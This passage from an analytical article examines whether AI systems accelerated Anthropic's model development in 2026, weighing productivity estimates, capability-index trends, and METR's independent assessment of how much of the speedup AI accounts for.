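The last argument concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this sped up overall progress less than twofold, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It estimated that a twofold speedup would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. If progress grows as a power of researchers' output, the exponent would be about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress only 1.3-fold.

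Other researchers use a much higher exponent for labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Quadrupling labour then speeds up progress 2.1-fold, enough to pass Anthropic's threshold. The survey answers may exaggerate the real increase in useful labour, since people can save time on tasks that weren't limiting their progress. Still, the conclusion that AI wasn't responsible depended on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

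### Did the bend last?

At first, the jump in capability didn't seem to extend beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and it was only 1.0 point above the old AECI trend, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 didn't change the slope ratio, which counts only record-setting models. But if Anthropic's methods had suddenly improved a lot, one might expect Opus to benefit too. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, so some of its lead may have come from size.

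Epoch AI's public index showed no break that summer either. Its list of record-setting models leaves out Mythos Preview. Anthropic released its next model in the class as Mythos 5 for approved organizations and as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone else. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend that had held since 2024. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, about two points below the trend.

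In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traces estimates of the speedup through Anthropic's autumn releases, from at least 1.5-fold in the system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7-fold in one for Haiku, a smaller model. On 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

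Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding nineteen months. The 95 per cent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Unreleased internal models extend the trend line past Mythos Preview, and it stays steep. With public models alone, Mowshowitz notes, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress before and after it ran at the old rate. The internal results are much better evidence than a slope ratio that depends on one score, although outsiders can't check them.

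Four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a score of 174 for it, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before the model existed, predicted about 168, with a 90 per cent interval from 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend, at the edge of the range expected from ordinary scatter. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same within days, which makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's score was luck.

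| Model or period | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AECI | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3; 5.8 points above trend |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | AECI | 1.0 point above trend |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | ECI | 0.5 points above trend |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | ECI | 2.1 points below trend |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | AECI | Slope ratio of 1.9 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | ECI | About 6 points above trend |

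The bend has lasted on Anthropic's index, but the evidence for one is weaker across the field as a whole. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic could also have been catching up, which would steepen its line without affecting the overall record. The public record rose at 27 points a year from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, about double the previous rate, but that rate is based on two models over five months and has the same weakness as the first slope ratio for Mythos Preview.

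A higher ECI score is also weak evidence that a model can do work that is hard to grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Which part of the formula changed?

Unlike the public indexes, METR tried to find the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. That removes the first row of the earlier table and leaves faster efficiency gains or a larger s as possible causes.

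METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview reasonably well, with people starting the acceleration and AI increasingly sustaining it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. In a separate review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

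Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but, after allowing for growth in research compute, attributes less than half of it to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, because extra ideas are little use until someone tests them. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent. If this is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests, which matters to regulators.

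This dispute is about who or what produced the improvements. Settling it wouldn't show whether they were constant-factor gains or steeper curves, which would look the same in the AECI. Automated researchers could double the trend rate by finding many small efficiency gains, without changing an exponent. A single method with a better exponent could also raise the rate, and its effect would last for as long as compute kept growing.

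Anthropic has the data to tell these apart. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw internal figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. But Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it.
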